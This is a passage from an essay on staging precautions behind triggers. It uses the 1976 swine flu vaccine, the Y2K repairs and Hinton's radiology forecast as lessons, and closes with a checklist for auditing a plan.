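
The decision to vaccinate was easier to defend than its outcome suggests. In their government study, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg found that the experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. The flu pandemic of 1957 killed about 116,000 Americans by one estimate. A 2% chance of a repeat means about 2,300 expected deaths, so a vaccine that prevented half of them would have saved about 1,150 lives on average. Vaccinating all 218 million Americans would have caused roughly 2,000 cases of paralysis and, at the same death rate, about 130 deaths. Nobody knew about that side effect in March, but the programme could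 have been worthwhile even with it.

The main weakness of the 1976 US swine flu programme was that the government treated making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision. Production took months and had to start in spring, but injections could have waited for a trigger, such as confirmed spread between people anywhere outside Fort Dix. At least one member of the government's advisory committee, E. Russell Alexander, favoured stockpiling the vaccine. By October the southern hemisphere's flu season had passed without the virus, so almost nobody would have received the vaccine under this plan.

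Those who wanted to vaccinate at once reasonably replied that flu spreads faster than a vaccination campaign. At the actual rate of about 4 million people a week, vaccinating the whole country would have taken a year, and a stockpile removes only the manufacturing delay. A sensible compromise would have been to rehearse the campaign, offer the first doses to those most likely to die of flu, and store the rest. This would still have paralyzed some people, and many would still have considered it a waste.

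The Year 2000 problem is harder to judge. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business would spend about $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The economist John Quiggin has argued that much of the work was unnecessary, since countries that did far less, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries relied less on old computer systems and benefited from fixes that software suppliers had made for everyone. The problem did cause some errors, including at a laboratory in Sheffield, where a computer miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women in England wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

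Both sides are probably right about different computers. It was worth repairing a bank's central records, but often not worth replacing a small shop's working till. Organisations could have cheaply tested which systems would fail by setting the clock forward on a copy of each. They could then have repaired the ones whose failure would endanger lives or large sums, and left the others until they broke. Spending on the less important repairs could also have depended on a trigger. Many governments and companies began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and when this caused little trouble in their accounts, they had grounds to scale back those repairs.

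The forecast about radiologists is a closer parallel to today's warnings. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now", because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. By 2025 American regulators had cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology. Yet according to Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress*, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, and vacancies and pay were very high. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's speech. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

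He was much more accurate about what AI would be able to do than about what would happen to radiologists' jobs. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, hospitals ordered more scans, and regulators and insurers still wanted a doctor to be responsible. If hospitals had followed his advice and stopped training radiologists, the damage would have taken years to repair, because American doctors train for about five years after medical school to become radiologists. A hospital system that stopped training them in 2017 and resumed in 2022 would have had no new radiologists until 2027.

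By the sorting questions, halting radiologist training was an obvious measure to hold, because it was expensive, slow to reverse and useful in only one future. Hospitals could have started at once on teaching trainees to work with AI, which would have helped however fast AI improved. A suitable trigger for cutting training places would have been a fall, sustained for two years, in the hours of work hospitals needed from radiologists, and a first cut of 10% would have been enough. Jobs are the field where Sarma and colleagues would wait for observed effects before acting, and on this evidence they are right.

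### Auditing a plan

An auditor can use the following questions to check someone else's plan or their own. The sixth question requires a demonstration, because the September stop also seemed workable in writing but failed in practice.

1. Does each measure have a lead time that includes approval, hiring and testing?
2. Would the measures that start now still be useful if AI progress slowed?
3. Does every slow, expensive measure have a cheap first stage, and by how many months does that stage shorten the rest?
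4. Who measures each trigger, how often, and do they answer to the people who would have to pay for the response?
5. At the fastest plausible pace, would the trigger fire at least one lead time before the danger, after allowing for delays in measurement?
6. Has the organisation rehearsed the response from the first alert to the finished action, and what happens if the automatic part fails?
7. Who can change the trigger, and must they publish the change and their reasons?
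8. What ends the measure, and on what date will someone reconsider a trigger that has never fired?
9. Where does the organisation record false alarms and missed ones, with the probability it gave beforehand and the full cost afterwards?
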